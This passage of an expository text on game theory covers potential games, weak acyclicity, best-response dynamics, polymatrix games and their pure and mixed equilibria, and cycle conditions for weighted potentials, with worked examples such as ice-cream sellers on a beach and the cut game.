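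With an exact or ordinal potential $P$, the pure equilibria are exactly the profiles where no single player's change raises $P$. With a generalised ordinal potential, every such profile is an equilibrium, but there may be others. *Equilibria and Approximate Equilibria in Infinite Potential Games* (Voorneveld, 1996) gives the extreme example of a game in which two players always receive 0. Every profile is then an equilibrium and every function is a generalised ordinal potential, so the profiles where no single player's change raises the function can leave out almost all the equilibria.

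Voorneveld and Norde (1996), in *A Characterization of Ordinal Potential Games*, showed that a finite game has an ordinal potential exactly when it has no weak improvement cycle, which is a closed sequence of single-player changes in which no mover loses and at least one gains. The four-cell game has such a cycle, made up of the three improving moves and the column player's switch from Right back to Left, which leaves that player's payoff unchanged, so it has no ordinal potential. If no player is ever indifferent between two strategies, every move in a weak improvement cycle is a strict gain, so any such game with a generalised ordinal potential also has an ordinal one.

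### Infinite strategy sets

Voorneveld and Norde's result needs an extra condition when players have uncountably many strategies, because some rankings of uncountably many profiles cannot be represented by real numbers. The standard example ranks the points of a square by their first coordinate and breaks ties by the second. *A potential approach for ordinal games* avoids the condition by defining the potential as a ranking of profiles instead of a real-valued function.

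A game with an exact potential may also have no equilibrium. Suppose two players each name a whole number and receive their own number minus the other's. The sum of the two numbers is an exact potential, but each player always wants to name a larger number, so there is no equilibrium. Voorneveld proved that if a game has a generalised ordinal potential and at most one player has infinitely many strategies, then for any $\varepsilon > 0$ and any target payoff, some profile leaves each player either unable to gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy alone or already receiving at least the target.

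He also constructed an ordinal potential game in which each of two players chooses a number between 0 and 1 and the payoffs are continuous, but no ordinal potential has a maximum. Every ordinal potential keeps rising along a staircase of points that approaches (0, 0). The point (0, 0) is nevertheless a pure equilibrium, because a player who deviates from it alone still gets 0.

Ewerhart found a condition that a smooth game with a generalised ordinal potential must satisfy at any equilibrium inside the strategy intervals. When each player's payoff is strictly concave in their own strategy at that point, if one player's best response rises with the other's strategy, the other's best response cannot fall as the first player's strategy rises. If it did, the players could circle the equilibrium on a small rectangle and gain at every step, much as in matching pennies.

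### Best-response potentials

Suppose Ana and Ben sell ice cream on a beach with five spots in a row and one customer at each spot. Customers walk to the nearer seller, and a customer halfway between them splits their custom equally. Ana starts at spot 4 and Ben at spot 1, so Ana has three customers and Ben two. Consider these moves:

1. Ana moves to spot 2 and has four customers.
2. Ben, left with one customer, moves to spot 5 and has two.
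3. Ana, down to three customers, moves to spot 4 and has four.
4. Ben, again left with one, moves back to spot 1 and has two.

Every move gains the mover a customer, and the sellers are back where they started. The game therefore has no generalised ordinal potential.

Best responses do not loop here. When Ana is at spot 2, Ben's best response is spot 3, where he has three customers. Ana then joins him at spot 3, and neither gains by leaving. A seller's best response is always to stand one step closer to the middle than the rival, or in the middle if the rival is there. A best-response potential for this game equals 3 if both sellers are in the middle, 2 if one is in the middle and the other next to it, 1 if one is at an end and the other next to that end, and 0 otherwise.

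Iimura, von Mouche and Watanabe (2017) proved that location games on a finite row of points have a best-response potential, whether demand is fixed or falls with distance. However, these games generally lack the finite improvement property.

*Best-response potential games* (Voorneveld, 2000) introduced the best-response potential. When a player switches from a strategy that is not a best response to one that is, the potential $P$ rises, because the new strategy maximises $P$ given the other players' strategies and the old one did not. In a finite game, every run of best-response dynamics therefore ends at a pure equilibrium.

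The definition also requires $P$ to be equal at all of a player's best responses when there are several. The four-cell game above therefore has no best-response potential. Its three improving moves are all best responses, so $P$ would have to rise from (Top, Left) to (Top, Right), but the column player is indifferent between those two cells, so $P$ would also have to be equal at both. *Ordinal Games* extends Voorneveld's characterisation: a best-response potential exists exactly when there is no best-response cycle, which is a loop of moves to best responses where at least one mover gains.

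In a finite game, every best-response path ends exactly when some function rises with every switch from a worse strategy to a best response, because Milchtaich's proof applies unchanged if we keep only these moves. *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions* shows that such a function exists for games in which each player's best response increases with an aggregate of the others' choices. The aggregate may count some choices positively and others negatively, but the players' influence on each other must be reciprocal.

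### Weak acyclicity

In the three-player game from Heinrich and colleagues, play can reach an equilibrium, but best responses can also loop. Milchtaich gives another game of the same size in which play can reach an equilibrium from every profile. The table labels each player's two strategies 0 and 1.

| Profile | Payoffs | Who can gain, and where play goes |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1, 1, 1 | Nobody |
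| 100 | 0, 1, 0 | Player 1 to 000, player 3 to 101 |
| 010 | 0, 0, 1 | Player 2 to 000, player 1 to 110 |
| 001 | 1, 0, 0 | Player 3 to 000, player 2 to 011 |
| 110 | 1, 0, 1 | Player 2 to 100 |
| 011 | 1, 1, 0 | Player 3 to 010 |
| 101 | 0, 1, 1 | Player 1 to 001 |
| 111 | 0, 0, 0 | Player 1 to 011, player 2 to 101, player 3 to 110 |

The only pure equilibrium is 000, and the players can reach it from any profile in at most three moves. But the six profiles other than 000 and 111 form a loop. If the players take turns in the order 1, 2, 3, starting with player 1 at 101, they go around the loop forever. In the order 3, 2, 1, they reach 000 from every starting profile.

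A weakly acyclic game has a weak potential, a function such that at every profile that is not an equilibrium, at least one improving move raises it. One such function is minus the number of moves on the shortest improvement path to an equilibrium. In Milchtaich's game it is 0 at 000, −1 at the three profiles with a single 1, −2 at those with two and −3 at 111. Play can loop because some improving moves lower this function by going from a profile with one 1 to a profile with two.

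Ruling out the moves that lower a weak potential ensures that play stops. Milchtaich calls a rule that permits only some improving moves a priority rule if it always permits at least one when play is not at an equilibrium. A finite game is weakly acyclic exactly when some priority rule has no loops. An earlier version of his paper, *Schedulers, Potentials and Weak Potentials in Weakly Acyclic Games*, called such a rule a "scheduler". In Apt and Simon's *A Classification of Weakly Acyclic Games* (2012), a scheduler only chooses who moves next, though its choice may depend on the whole history of play.

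Choosing which player moves is not always enough to reach an equilibrium. Suppose Ana has a third option in matching pennies that pays her 1 if Ben shows tails and −1 if he shows heads, and Ben prefers tails when she uses it. The third option and tails then form a pure equilibrium. When Ana shows heads and Ben shows tails, she gains equally by switching to tails, which continues the loop, or to the third option, which ends play. Only one player can gain at each profile on the loop, so a scheduler that picks the mover cannot make Ana leave it. A priority rule can, by forbidding her switch to tails there and leaving only the third option.

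If players make improving moves in random order, play reaches a pure equilibrium with probability 1, and nobody needs to know which moves to forbid. Suppose that at each step every improving move has a positive chance of being the next one. Let $p$ be the smallest of these chances and $L$ the largest number of moves that any profile needs to reach an equilibrium. From any profile, play follows a shortest path to an equilibrium, and so reaches one within $L$ moves, with probability at least $p^L$. The probability that play has not reached one after $kL$ moves is therefore at most $(1 - p^L)^k$, which tends to zero as $k$ grows. If players make only best responses, the same proof requires a path of best responses from every profile to an equilibrium.

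If the next player to move in Milchtaich's game is chosen uniformly at random from those who can gain, play goes from 100 to 000 with probability 1/2. Otherwise it goes to 101 and then 001, from which it again goes to 000 with probability 1/2. Reaching 000 from 100 takes three moves on average, and the probability of not having reached it after 20 moves is 1 in 1,024. In large games $p^L$ can be tiny, so the proof gives no useful upper bound on the waiting time.

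Finite games in which players move in sequence and see all earlier moves, as in chess, are always weakly acyclic. Milchtaich credits this result to Nikolai Kukushkin. A strategy in such a game is a plan for every situation that might arise, and loops come from changes to the parts of plans that play never reaches.

Suppose player 1 goes left or right, and player 2 then picks one of two outcomes. The payoffs are (1, 0) or (2, 1) after left, and (3, 2) or (0, 3) after right. Player 1 starts on the left, and player 2 plans to pick (2, 1) after left and (3, 2) after right.

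1. Player 1 switches to the right and gets 3 instead of 2.
2. Player 2 switches to (0, 3) after right, gaining 1, and also changes the plan after left to (1, 0), which costs nothing because play is on the right.
3. Player 1 goes back to the left and gets 1 instead of 0.
4. Player 2 switches to (2, 1) after left, gaining 1, and restores (3, 2) after right, again at no cost.

All four moves are best responses, and they bring the players back to the start. If players never change their plans for situations that play does not reach, every improvement path ends.

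Fabrikant, Jaggard and Schapira (2011), in *On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games*, list other weakly acyclic games, including a model of internet routing with backup routes and important cases of congestion games where players have different payoffs from the same resource. They also proved that a finite game is weakly acyclic if it has exactly one pure equilibrium and so does every smaller game made by deleting strategies but leaving each player at least one. Milchtaich's three-player game meets this condition. Satoru Takahashi and Tetsuo Yamamori showed in 2002 that having at least one pure equilibrium in each of the smaller games is not enough.

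Zhao and Chai (2024), in *A Sufficient Condition for Weakly Acyclic games with Applications*, note that testing for weak acyclicity in general is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the input size and no limit on time.

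## Polymatrix games and what pairwise payoffs give on their own

A game with many players quickly becomes too large to write out in full, but people often deal with each other in pairs. Suppose Cleo joins Ana and Ben, and each of the three pairs plays the messaging game, where both players get 2 if they both choose app A, 1 if they both choose app B, and nothing otherwise. Each person installs only one app and uses it with both of the others. If Ana and Ben choose A and Cleo chooses B, Ana gets 2 from Ben and nothing from Cleo, for a total of 2.

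This is a polymatrix game. Its players are the points of a graph, and each edge carries a two-player game between the players it joins, the edge game. Every player picks one strategy, uses it in all their edge games and receives the sum of the payoffs:

$$u_i(s) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} u_{ij}(s_i, s_j).$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of player $i$'s neighbours, and $u_{ij}$ is $i$'s payoff from the edge game with $j$. If players could choose a separate strategy for each edge, the game would split into independent two-player games.

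Polymatrix games go back to Janovskaja (1968), in *Equilibrium points in polymatrix games*. Later papers spell her name Yanovskaya. The other early source is Howson (1972), in *Equilibria of Polymatrix Games*. According to Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2014), in *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Polymatrix Games*, the original definition covered only complete graphs, where every pair of players plays a game. Leaving out an edge is equivalent to including an edge game that always pays zero, so the two definitions allow the same games.

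### Size

A general game with $n$ players and $m$ strategies each has $n m^n$ payoffs, one for each player in each strategy profile. A polymatrix game has at most $n(n-1)m^2$, because it has at most $n(n-1)/2$ edge games with $2m^2$ payoffs each. With ten players and two strategies each, a general game takes 10,240 numbers and a polymatrix game at most 360. With twenty players, a general game takes 20,971,520 and a polymatrix game at most 1,520.

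Not all 360 numbers are independent, because different sets of edge games can add up to the same total game. Suppose app A charges Ana a fee of 1. We can subtract the fee from her payoffs in the edge game with Ben, subtract it in the one with Cleo, or take half from each, and her total payoff is the same. If we subtract the whole fee in the game with Ben, the game with Cleo still gives both players equal payoffs, but the game with Ben does not. Subtracting it in the game with Cleo reverses this. Whether an edge game gives both players equal payoffs can therefore depend on how we divide the total payoffs among the edge games.

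For each of a player's two strategies, we need ten numbers to give their total payoff, a base number and an adjustment for each of the nine other players who might switch. That makes 200 numbers for all ten players. The other 160 only determine how we divide the payoffs among the edges. Cai, Candogan and colleagues use this freedom in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*. They proved that if all players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, one can rewrite the edge games so that the two payoffs in each have a constant sum, without changing any player's total.

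### What no sum over pairs can reproduce

Suppose Ana wants a group chat with Ben and Cleo, so her payoff is 1 if all three choose A and 0 otherwise. When Ana is on A, Ben's move from B to A raises her payoff by 1 if Cleo is on A and doesn't change it if Cleo is on B. In a polymatrix game, Ben's move would change Ana's payoff by the same amount in both cases, because it affects only what she gets from her edge game with him. So no edge games can produce this payoff. If the effect of each opponent's move on a player never depends on what the other opponents do, we can build the edge games by adding up those effects one opponent at a time.

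The group chat does fit into a graphical game, a broader class that Kearns, Littman and Singh (2013) describe in *Graphical Models for Game Theory*. In a graphical game, too, a player's payoff depends only on the neighbours in a graph, but it may depend on their joint choice in any way. Every polymatrix game is a graphical game on the same graph. If everyone has two strategies, describing the payoffs of a player with three neighbours takes 16 numbers in a graphical game and 12 in a polymatrix game. With nine neighbours, it takes 1,024 and 36. On a complete graph, a graphical game can represent any game, but it takes as many numbers as the full payoff table.

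Pairwise payoffs also limit which sets of pure equilibria are possible. In *The Polymatrix Gap Conjecture*, Naumov and Simonelli (2021) give a game with four players who each choose 0 or 1. Its pure equilibria are the profile where everyone chooses 0 and the four profiles where exactly three players choose 1. They prove that no polymatrix game has exactly these pure equilibria.

To see why, suppose a polymatrix game has all five. Let $D$ be what player 1 gains by choosing 1 instead of 0, given the other three players' choices. Each of the others changes $D$ by a fixed amount when they go from 0 to 1, so

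$$D(1,1,0) + D(1,0,1) + D(0,1,1) = D(0,0,0) + 2D(1,1,1).$$

The terms on the left cannot be negative, because in three of the equilibria player 1 chooses 1 along with two others. $D(0,0,0)$ cannot be positive, because everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium. So $D(1,1,1)$ is at least zero, and player 1 cannot gain by switching to 0 when everyone chooses 1. The same holds for the other players, so everyone choosing 1 is a sixth equilibrium.

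### Mixed equilibria

Expected payoffs are simpler in a polymatrix game than in a general game. Suppose Ben and Cleo each choose A half the time. If Ana chooses A, she expects 1 from each of them, whether they toss separate coins or share one. Her expected payoff depends only on each opponent's own probabilities, not on whether their choices are linked. This isn't true of the group chat, where Ana's expected payoff is 1/4 if they toss separate coins and 1/2 if they share one.

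Let $x_{ia}$ be the probability with which player $i$ uses strategy $a$. The expected payoff of strategy $a$ to player $i$ is

$$U_{ia}(x) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \sum_b u_{ij}(a,b)\, x_{jb},$$

which is linear in the opponents' probabilities. In a general game with three or more players, it would contain products of different opponents' probabilities. The profile $x$ is an equilibrium exactly when there is a number $w_i$ for each player such that, for every strategy $a$,

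$$x_{ia} \ge 0, \qquad w_i - U_{ia}(x) \ge 0, \qquad x_{ia}\,\bigl(w_i - U_{ia}(x)\bigr) = 0.$$

The number $w_i$ is the best payoff that player $i$ can get, and the last condition means that players use only best responses. This is called a linear complementarity problem because the conditions are linear except for the requirement that at least one of the two quantities in each pair is zero.

Howson used this form to prove that an equilibrium exists by a method that also finds one. The method generalises the "almost-complementary" paths used for linear complementarity problems. Points on such a path satisfy all the conditions, except that one of the products need not be zero, and the path ends where that product is zero too. The path can be long, and no known method finds a mixed equilibrium quickly in every polymatrix game.

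The same conditions imply that a polymatrix game with rational payoffs always has an equilibrium with rational probabilities. With ten players and two strategies each, every player uses only the first strategy, only the second or both, so there are $3^{10}$ = 59,049 patterns. For each pattern, the conditions are linear equations and inequalities in the probabilities. By Nash's theorem, at least one pattern has a solution, and if a linear system with rational coefficients has a solution, it also has a rational one.

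General three-player games have no such guarantee. Kearns and colleagues recount that Nash gave a three-player game with rational payoffs whose only equilibrium has irrational probabilities. His game is therefore not a polymatrix game.

### Private information as a polymatrix game

In a two-player Bayesian game, chance assigns each player a type from a known distribution, and each learns only their own type. Howson and Rosenthal (1974), in *Bayesian Equilibria of Finite Two-Person Games with Incomplete Information*, showed that the equilibria of such a game are the equilibria of a certain polymatrix game.

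Deligkas and colleagues describe the construction. Each type becomes a separate player, and an edge joins every type of one original player to every type of the other. Two types of the same player never meet, so no edge joins them. On each edge, a type's payoffs are those of the original game multiplied by the probability that type assigns to meeting the other. A type's total payoff over its edges is then its expected payoff in the Bayesian game. An $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the polymatrix game is also an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the Bayesian game.

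Suppose Ana does not know whether Ben is friendly or is avoiding her. Friendly Ben has the usual payoffs, while avoiding Ben gets 1 if their apps differ and 0 if they match. Ana gets 2 for sharing A and 1 for sharing B with either type of Ben. The players in the polymatrix game are Ana, friendly Ben and avoiding Ben. If Ben is friendly with probability 3/4, sharing A gives Ana 1.5 with friendly Ben and 0.5 with avoiding Ben, and sharing B gives her half as much. Both types of Ben know that they face Ana, so their payoffs do not change.

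If Ana chooses A, friendly Ben also chooses A and avoiding Ben chooses B. She gets 1.5 and would get only 0.25 by switching, so this is a pure equilibrium. If the probability that Ben is friendly is instead 1/4, the game has no pure equilibrium. When Ana chooses A and both versions of Ben respond as before, she gets 0.5 but would get 0.75 on B. When she chooses B, the two versions of Ben swap apps, and she gets 0.25 but would get 1.5 on A.

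*An Empirical Study on Computing Equilibria in Polymatrix Games* (2016) applies the construction to Colonel Blotto games, in which players distribute soldiers over several hills. The types differ in how many soldiers they have or how much they value each hill. Aviad Rubinstein reverses the construction in *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014). He starts from a polymatrix game whose players form two sides, with edges only between the sides, and turns each side into one player whose types are the players on that side.

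### No guarantee of a pure equilibrium

A polymatrix game may have no pure equilibrium, even if every edge game has one. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 gets 1 for matching player 2, player 2 gets 1 for matching player 3, and player 3 gets 1 for differing from player 1. All other payoffs are zero. In each edge game only one player can get a nonzero payoff, so the edge game has a pure equilibrium. But a pure equilibrium of the whole game would require players 1 and 2 to match, players 2 and 3 to match, and players 3 and 1 to differ, which is impossible.

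Best-response dynamics therefore never stops. From three heads, player 3 switches to tails, then player 2 follows, then player 1. All three now show tails, so player 3 switches back to heads, and the other two follow in the same order. This loop has six profiles, and at each one only one player can gain by switching. In the two remaining profiles, where players 1 and 3 match and player 2 differs, any of the three can gain by switching, and every such move leads into the loop. The game's only equilibrium is for each player to toss a fair coin.

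The trouble does not come only from a player who wants to differ. Apt, Simon and Wojtczak (2019), in *Coordination Games on Weighted Directed Graphs*, study polymatrix games in which players choose colours and gain only by matching certain others, apart from fixed bonuses for some colours. Their examples include a ring of three players with no pure equilibrium:

| Player | Can choose | Gains by matching | Gets a bonus for |
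|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a or b | Player 3 | a |
| 2 | a or c | Player 1 | c |
| 3 | b or c | Player 2 | b |

Suppose a match gives a payoff of 2 and a bonus gives 1, so players match when they can and otherwise take the bonus. If player 3 chooses b, player 1 also chooses b, player 2 cannot match b and takes c, and player 3 then prefers c. If player 3 chooses c, player 1 takes a, player 2 matches a, and player 3 then prefers b.

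With only two colours, blue and red, and no bonuses, a pure equilibrium always exists, and Apt and colleagues give a way to reach one in at most $2n$ moves. First, players who gain by switching to blue do so, one at a time, until nobody else would gain. Then players who gain by switching to red do so, also one at a time. Each switch to red makes red more attractive and blue less so, so no red player wants to switch to blue. When the switches to red stop, nobody can gain by changing colour.

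Play in other orders can still go on forever. Suppose three players in a ring each want to match the one before, and player 1 starts on red and the others on blue. Player 2 copies player 1 and turns red, then player 1 copies player 3 and turns blue. Player 2 is now the only red player, so the same moves can repeat one place further round the ring. These games are weakly acyclic but lack the finite improvement property.

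A pure equilibrium also exists in any polymatrix game where the influences between players form no directed cycle. We can then order the players so that each one's payoff depends only on their own choice and the choices of earlier players. If they choose best responses in that order, nobody can gain by switching afterwards.

### Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists

Apt and colleagues proved that deciding whether a general polymatrix game has a pure equilibrium is strongly NP-complete. Checking a proposed equilibrium is easy, but a fast method for deciding whether one exists would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. "Strongly" means that the problem stays this hard when its numbers are small, and this one does even when every payoff in every edge game is 0 or 1.

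Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause has three alternatives, such as "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_3$ is true".

1. Each variable becomes a player who chooses true or false and always gets zero, so is content with either.
2. Each clause becomes a copy of a three-player game with no pure equilibrium, much like the ring above. Each of its players represents one of the clause's alternatives.
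3. Each of these players has an extra option, which pays 4 if the variable's player has chosen the value that makes the alternative true. That is more than the player could get from any other option.

If an assignment satisfies a clause, at least one of the clause's three players chooses the option with payoff 4 and keeps it, which breaks the circle and lets the other two settle. If the clause is not satisfied, the extra options have payoff 0 and the three players never settle. The game therefore has a pure equilibrium exactly when the puzzle has a solution. To use only payoffs of 0 and 1, the proof replaces each larger payoff with a group of extra players who copy the relevant choice.

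The difficulty comes from the compact description. Given a game's full payoff table, we can check every profile in time roughly proportional to the table's size. A polymatrix game with 40 players and two strategies each takes at most 6,240 numbers to describe, but it has over a trillion profiles to check.

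## When a polymatrix game has a potential

A polymatrix game has an exact potential if and only if every edge game has one, and the potential of the whole game is then the sum of the edge potentials. So in every polymatrix game described above where best-response dynamics can go on forever, at least one edge game has no exact potential.

### Testing one edge at a time

Suppose every edge game has an exact potential $P_{ij}$, and let

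$$P(s) = \sum_{\text{edges } ij} P_{ij}(s_i, s_j).$$

Suppose every edge game has an exact potential $P_{ij}$, and let $P$ be the sum of these potentials over all edges. When player $i$ switches strategy, only the terms for $i$'s edges can change. Each changes by $i$'s gain in that edge game, and these gains add up to $i$'s total gain, so $P$ is an exact potential of the whole game. *Complexity of Efficient Outcomes in Binary-Action Polymatrix Games* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2023) calls games of this kind pairwise-potential.

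For the converse, suppose the whole game has an exact potential. Pick two neighbours $i$ and $j$, hold everyone else's strategies fixed, and go round a loop of the four-step test. When player $i$ moves from $a$ to $a'$, the gain is

$$\bigl[u_{ij}(a',b) - u_{ij}(a,b)\bigr] + \sum_{k \ne j} \bigl[u_{ik}(a',s_k) - u_{ik}(a,s_k)\bigr].$$

The sum over $k$ is what $i$ gains from third players by moving from $a$ to $a'$. Third players do not move during the loop, so $i$ loses the same amount when it moves back, and the two terms cancel. The same happens for $j$, which leaves only the four-step sum of the edge game. This sum must be zero because the whole game has an exact potential, so the edge game passes the test and has an exact potential too.

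How we divide payoffs among the edges does not affect the result of the four-step loop test. Ana's fee for app A, for example, depends only on her own strategy, so it cancels over every loop, whichever edge game we put it in.

When each player has two strategies, 0 and 1, the test is a single equation per edge. Let

$$g_{ij} = \bigl[u_{ij}(1,1) - u_{ij}(0,1)\bigr] - \bigl[u_{ij}(1,0) - u_{ij}(0,0)\bigr].$$

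Player $j$'s influence on player $i$, written $g_{ij}$, is how much $i$'s gain from switching to 1 grows when $j$ switches to 1. The edge game has an exact potential if and only if $g_{ij} = g_{ji}$. Testing a ten-player polymatrix game for a potential therefore takes at most 45 equations, one per edge, whereas a general game of that size takes 4,097 by Sandholm's count. If each player has $m$ strategies, each edge takes $(m-1)^2$ equations.

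Liu and Zhu also give a formula for the potential of a two-player game that passes. It starts with the row player's payoff table and adds to each column the column player's last-row payoff minus the row player's. In Serna's prisoner's dilemma, with silence as the last row, this adds 3 to the column where the second suspect informs and 0 to the other, so the potential is the number of informers plus 2.

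### Networks that pass

In a coordination edge, both players receive the same payoff in every outcome, and this common payoff is an exact potential for the edge game. If every edge is a coordination edge, the sum of the common payoffs is an exact potential for the whole game. Cai and Daskalakis note in *On Minmax Theorems for Multiplayer Games* that such a game therefore always has a pure equilibrium. The potential is half the total welfare, which counts each common payoff once for each player.

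We can also give each player a bonus or fee that depends only on their own choice. *Efficient Equilibria in Polymatrix Coordination Games* (2015) includes these individual preferences and obtains an exact potential by adding them to half the welfare from the edges. Because only the edge welfare is halved, the potential can rank outcomes differently from welfare. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo play the messaging game in all three pairs, and each pays a fee of 1.5 for using app A. If everyone uses A, welfare is 12 − 4.5 = 7.5 and the potential is 6 − 4.5 = 1.5. If everyone uses B, welfare is 6 and the potential is 3. Both profiles are equilibria, but the potential ranks them in the opposite order from welfare.

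A network also passes if every pair plays the same symmetric game with two strategies. In a symmetric game both players face the same payoff table, so each influences the other equally. *Evolutionary potential games on lattices* (2015) works out the conditions for larger symmetric games as well. With three strategies there is one equation. If $A_{ab}$ is the payoff from playing $a$ against $b$, it is

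$$(A_{12} - A_{21}) + (A_{23} - A_{32}) + (A_{31} - A_{13}) = 0.$$

Shapley's ring game fails the test for a potential. A player one step behind gets 1 and a player one step ahead gets 2, so the sum is −3 instead of 0. With $n$ strategies, the test consists of $(n-1)(n-2)/2$ independent equations, none of which depends on the shape of the network. *A Comprehensive Survey on STP Approach to Finite Games* (2021) states that if the basic two-player game has a potential, so does the networked game on any graph.

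### The cut game

In the cut game, each player picks one of two sides and earns the weights of their edges to players on the other side. Each edge game pays both players its weight if they differ and nothing if they match, so it is a coordination edge even though the players want to differ. The potential is the total weight of the edges that run between the two sides, which graph theorists call the weight of the cut. Take four players and these weights:

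| Edge | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 1–4 | 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

All four players start on the same side, where nobody earns anything.

1. Player 1 crosses over and earns 3 + 1 + 2 = 6. The potential rises from 0 to 6.
2. Player 4 now earns 1 from player 1 and would earn 4 from player 3 by crossing over. Player 4 crosses, gains 3, and the potential rises to 9.

Players 1 and 4 are now on one side and players 2 and 3 on the other. Switching would lower player 1's payoff from 5 to 1, player 2's from 3 to 2, player 3's from 6 to 2, and player 4's from 4 to 1, so play stops.

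The potential is higher, at 10, when players 1 and 3 are on one side and players 2 and 4 are on the other. Only the edge between players 1 and 3 is uncut. No profile has a higher potential, because players 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, and two of them must share a side. Play would have reached this profile if player 3 had made the second move instead of player 4. To reach it from the profile with potential 9, two players would have to switch. The route with the smallest loss is for player 2 to switch first, losing 1, and then for player 1 to switch, gaining 2.

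*Graphical Potential Games* (Babichenko and Tamuz, 2018) describes a variant of the cut game in which some edges are blue and others red. A player gains 1 for each blue neighbour who makes the same choice and loses 1 for each red neighbour who does. The sum of the edge potentials is the number of blue edges whose players match minus the number of red edges whose players match. A network can therefore contain any mix of friends and rivals and still have a potential, as long as each pair agrees on which they are.

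Whether players want to match does matter for finding the profile with the highest potential. Deligkas and colleagues show that with two strategies per player this is easy if, on every edge, the two profiles where the players match have potentials that add up to at least as much as those of the other two. Such an edge potential can be rewritten as

$$P_{ij}(s_i, s_j) = \alpha(s_i) + \beta(s_j) - \lambda\,[s_i \ne s_j], \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

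where the bracket is 1 if the players differ and 0 if they match. Maximising the total then means dividing the players into two groups so as to lose as little as possible. This is the minimum cut problem, for which fast algorithms exist. In the messaging game $\lambda$ is 1.5. In the cut game it is negative, and maximising the potential becomes the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard.

### Weighted potentials and the cycle condition

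The theorem fails if we replace exact potentials by weighted ones. Put three players in a triangle, let each choose 0 or 1, and let each earn 2 for matching the next player and 1 for matching the previous one. Player 2 comes after player 1, player 3 after player 2, and player 1 after player 3. On each edge both players want to match, and one of them earns twice as much from it as the other. An edge potential of 1 for a match therefore works with weights 2 and 1, so every edge game is a weighted potential game. Yet best responses can loop:

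(1,0,0) → (1,0,1) → (0,0,1) → (0,1,1) → (0,1,0) → (1,1,0) → (1,0,0)

At each step, the mover matches the previous player but not the next one, and gains 1 by switching. Because the loop consists of improving moves, the game has none of the potentials in the first four rows of the earlier table. The moves are also best responses, so it has no best-response potential either. The game has two pure equilibria, in which everyone makes the same choice. From (1,0,0), player 1, who matches nobody, could switch to 0, gain 3, and reach the equilibrium (0,0,0). The game is therefore weakly acyclic.

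The trouble is that each edge sets its own exchange rate between two players' payoffs, and the three rates are incompatible. To see what compatibility requires, suppose a polymatrix game with two strategies per player has a weighted potential with weights $w_i$. If we divide each player's payoffs by their weight, we get a polymatrix game with an exact potential. By the theorem, influences must then be equal on every edge, so

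$$\frac{g_{ij}}{w_i} = \frac{g_{ji}}{w_j}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{w_i}{w_j} = \frac{g_{ij}}{g_{ji}}.$$

Now go round any cycle of players $i_1, i_2, \dots, i_k$ and multiply the ratios. On the left every weight appears once above the line and once below, so the product is 1. On the right this gives

$$\frac{g_{i_1 i_2}}{g_{i_2 i_1}} \cdot \frac{g_{i_2 i_3}}{g_{i_3 i_2}} \cdots \frac{g_{i_k i_1}}{g_{i_1 i_k}} = 1.$$

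In the triangle each ratio is 2, so the product is 8. Player 1's weight would have to be twice player 2's, four times player 3's, and therefore eight times itself, which is impossible for a positive weight.

Conversely, if every ratio is positive and the product is 1 around every cycle, we can construct the weights. We give one player weight 1 and work outwards along the edges, setting each new player's weight from the ratio on the edge. If two routes lead to the same player, they form a cycle, so the condition ensures that they produce the same weight. In practice, we can assign weights along a tree that reaches every player and then check the remaining edges, without listing all the cycles.

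An edge where neither player influences the other imposes no condition, so we can leave it out. If only one influence is zero, or if the two have opposite signs as in matching pennies, no positive weights satisfy the condition, and the whole game has no weighted potential. With more than two strategies, we can compare the tables that remain after Sandholm's averaging test. One must be a positive multiple of the other, and this multiple replaces the ratio of influences.

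A tree has no cycles, so a polymatrix game on a tree has a weighted potential whenever every edge game does. If we remove the edge between players 1 and 3 from the triangle, players 1, 2 and 3 have weights 4, 2 and 1, and the potential is 1/2 for a match between players 1 and 2 plus 1 for a match between players 2 and 3. The same weights work if we keep the edge but change its payoffs so that a match gives player 1 four and player 3 one, because the ratios are then 2, 2 and 1/4, and their product is 1.

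The cycle condition is sufficient for play to stop but not necessary. Suppose player 3 in the original triangle instead earns 2 for matching player 2 and 1 for matching player 1. The product of the ratios is now 2, so there is no weighted potential. Play still stops, because players 2 and 3 now each gain most from matching the other. Once they match, neither moves again, and player 1 settles by copying player 2.

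Kleer and Schäfer (2020), in *Topological Price of Anarchy Bounds for Clustering Games on Networks*, found that a cycle condition is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that best-response dynamics converge in clustering games. In these games players choose colours, some pairs want to match and others to differ, and a pair that gets what it wants splits the weight of its edge by a fixed rule. Kleer and Schäfer proved that a rule guarantees convergence on a given network if and only if it is a generalised weighted Shapley rule. Under such a rule, each player has a single weight, and each pair splits its edge's weight in proportion to the two players' weights. Players may also have ranks, in which case a higher-ranked player gets the full weight of an edge shared with a lower-ranked one.

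The swapped triangle shows why the guarantee requires more than convergence in one game. Its edges are worth 3 between players 1 and 2, 4 between players 2 and 3, and 2 between players 3 and 1. Suppose the shares stay the same but the edges are worth 3, 3 and 3.5. Player 1 now gets 2 from player 2 and 1.75 from player 3. Player 2 gets 1.5 from player 3 and 1 from player 1. Player 3 gets 1.75 from player 1 and 1.5 from player 2. Each player again prefers to match the next, so the loop of six profiles returns.

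Ordinal potentials on the edges guarantee even less, because the whole game may have none, even on a tree. Suppose Ana plays matching pennies with Ben, where she wants to match, and gets an extra 3 for showing heads. Heads is then always better for her in that edge game, so play between the two would stop at heads for Ana and tails for Ben, and the edge game has an ordinal potential. In her game with Cleo, Ana gets 3 for showing tails, whatever Cleo does, and Cleo always gets 0, so that edge game has an ordinal potential too. In the combined game, Ana receives the 3 whichever side she shows, so her choice matters only for matching pennies with Ben, and play never stops.

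### From a potential back to pairs

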